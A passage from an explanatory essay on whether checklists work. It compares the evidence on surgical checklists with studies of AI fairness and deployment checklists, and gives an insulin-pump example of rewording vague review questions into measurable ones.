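One explanation for the Ontario result is that staff completed the form without having the conversations. Research summarised by Madaio, Stark and colleagues makes this plausible. Surgeons at first refused to use such checklists, and later studies found that the checklists worked better when hospitals fitted them to people's roles and existing routines. A government order does not by itself make them fit. Misuse of checklists also contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft makers had often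 written the checklists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant.

Another explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could account for some of the fall in deaths. The eight hospitals were also in a special programme, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. None of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists* assigned patients or hospitals to the checklist at random, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Under either explanation, a government that requires a checklist should not expect results as good as those of the hospitals that first tried it.

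A checklist for deciding whether to deploy an AI system is probably easier to complete without thinking than a surgical checklist. Surgeons can check whether they have the right patient, but "staff can take over" is a prediction about people who may not have been hired yet. Surgeons also learn within weeks whether a patient has recovered, while a loss of skill among staff can go unnoticed for years.

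Practitioners in the 2020 study feared the same problem, and one recalled people who had ticked everything on a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. With participants' help, Madaio and colleagues therefore wrote items that prompt teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms at moments when they already pause. They compare this to structural engineering, where a checklist can make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. This approach suits unforeseen situations better than a list of dangers would, but there is little research on whether engineers' checklists work.

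Later work found that adapting a checklist can be useful in itself. Several participants in the 2024 study thought that going through the items together would help colleagues notice problems and agree on what to do. One said that people keep this awareness after doing it a few times. But this takes work that employers seldom recognise. Madaio and colleagues draw on an analysis by Wong and others, which found that AI ethics toolkits focus on technical tasks, although much of the work is persuading colleagues and finding time. Checklists can also add to fatigue. One participant wanted to include fairness in existing privacy reviews so that people would not face another form, but reviewers could then think mainly about privacy.

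Neither study measured whether the checklist made any AI system fairer, and only 3 of the 13 people in the later study had already used the checklist. There are no studies of AI checklists comparable to the surgical studies. An organisation can at least test its own reviewers by giving them the documents from an old project that failed, with the names and outcome removed, and seeing whether they would approve the project.

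### What better wording can mend

Rewriting the questions helps most with vague terms. For an insulin pump, a hospital could replace the general questions with these:

| General question | Version for the pump |
|---|---|
| Is it dangerous in expected use? | Will the pump seriously harm fewer than 12 patients a year, the number harmed today, counting the mistakes that nurses are known to make? |
| What happens in unknown situations? | What does the pump do if its sensor gives impossible readings, and what do staff do if every pump stops at once? |
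| Can people take back control? | Do at least 19 in 20 nurses take over within 6 minutes, at night and without warning? |
| Will people lose skills? | Which doses must nurses be able to calculate unaided, how quickly, and who will test them in six months? |

These versions also make thoughtless ticking more difficult, because they are harder to answer with a bare "yes". The hospital can reduce the problem of changing models by adding the model's version and an expiry date to each answer. After that date the approval lapses unless somebody repeats the tests.

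Better wording cannot make a biased team neutral. A manager who wants the pump can still give optimistic estimates when a checklist asks for numbers, so the hospital needs a reviewer whom the manager cannot overrule. Nor can the hospital use a better-worded checklist to obtain information that only others have, such as a supplier's unannounced changes or the neighbouring hospitals' emergency plans. Regulators can require suppliers to disclose changes and hospitals to share incident reports, and professional bodies can test skills across a whole region.

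These institutions have faults too. A regulator may rely on the industry for expertise, and an outside reviewer may be too cautious for fear of blame. A small clinic may be unable to afford a review, but several clinics could share the cost of one, as long as each still tests whether its own staff can take over from the AI system.
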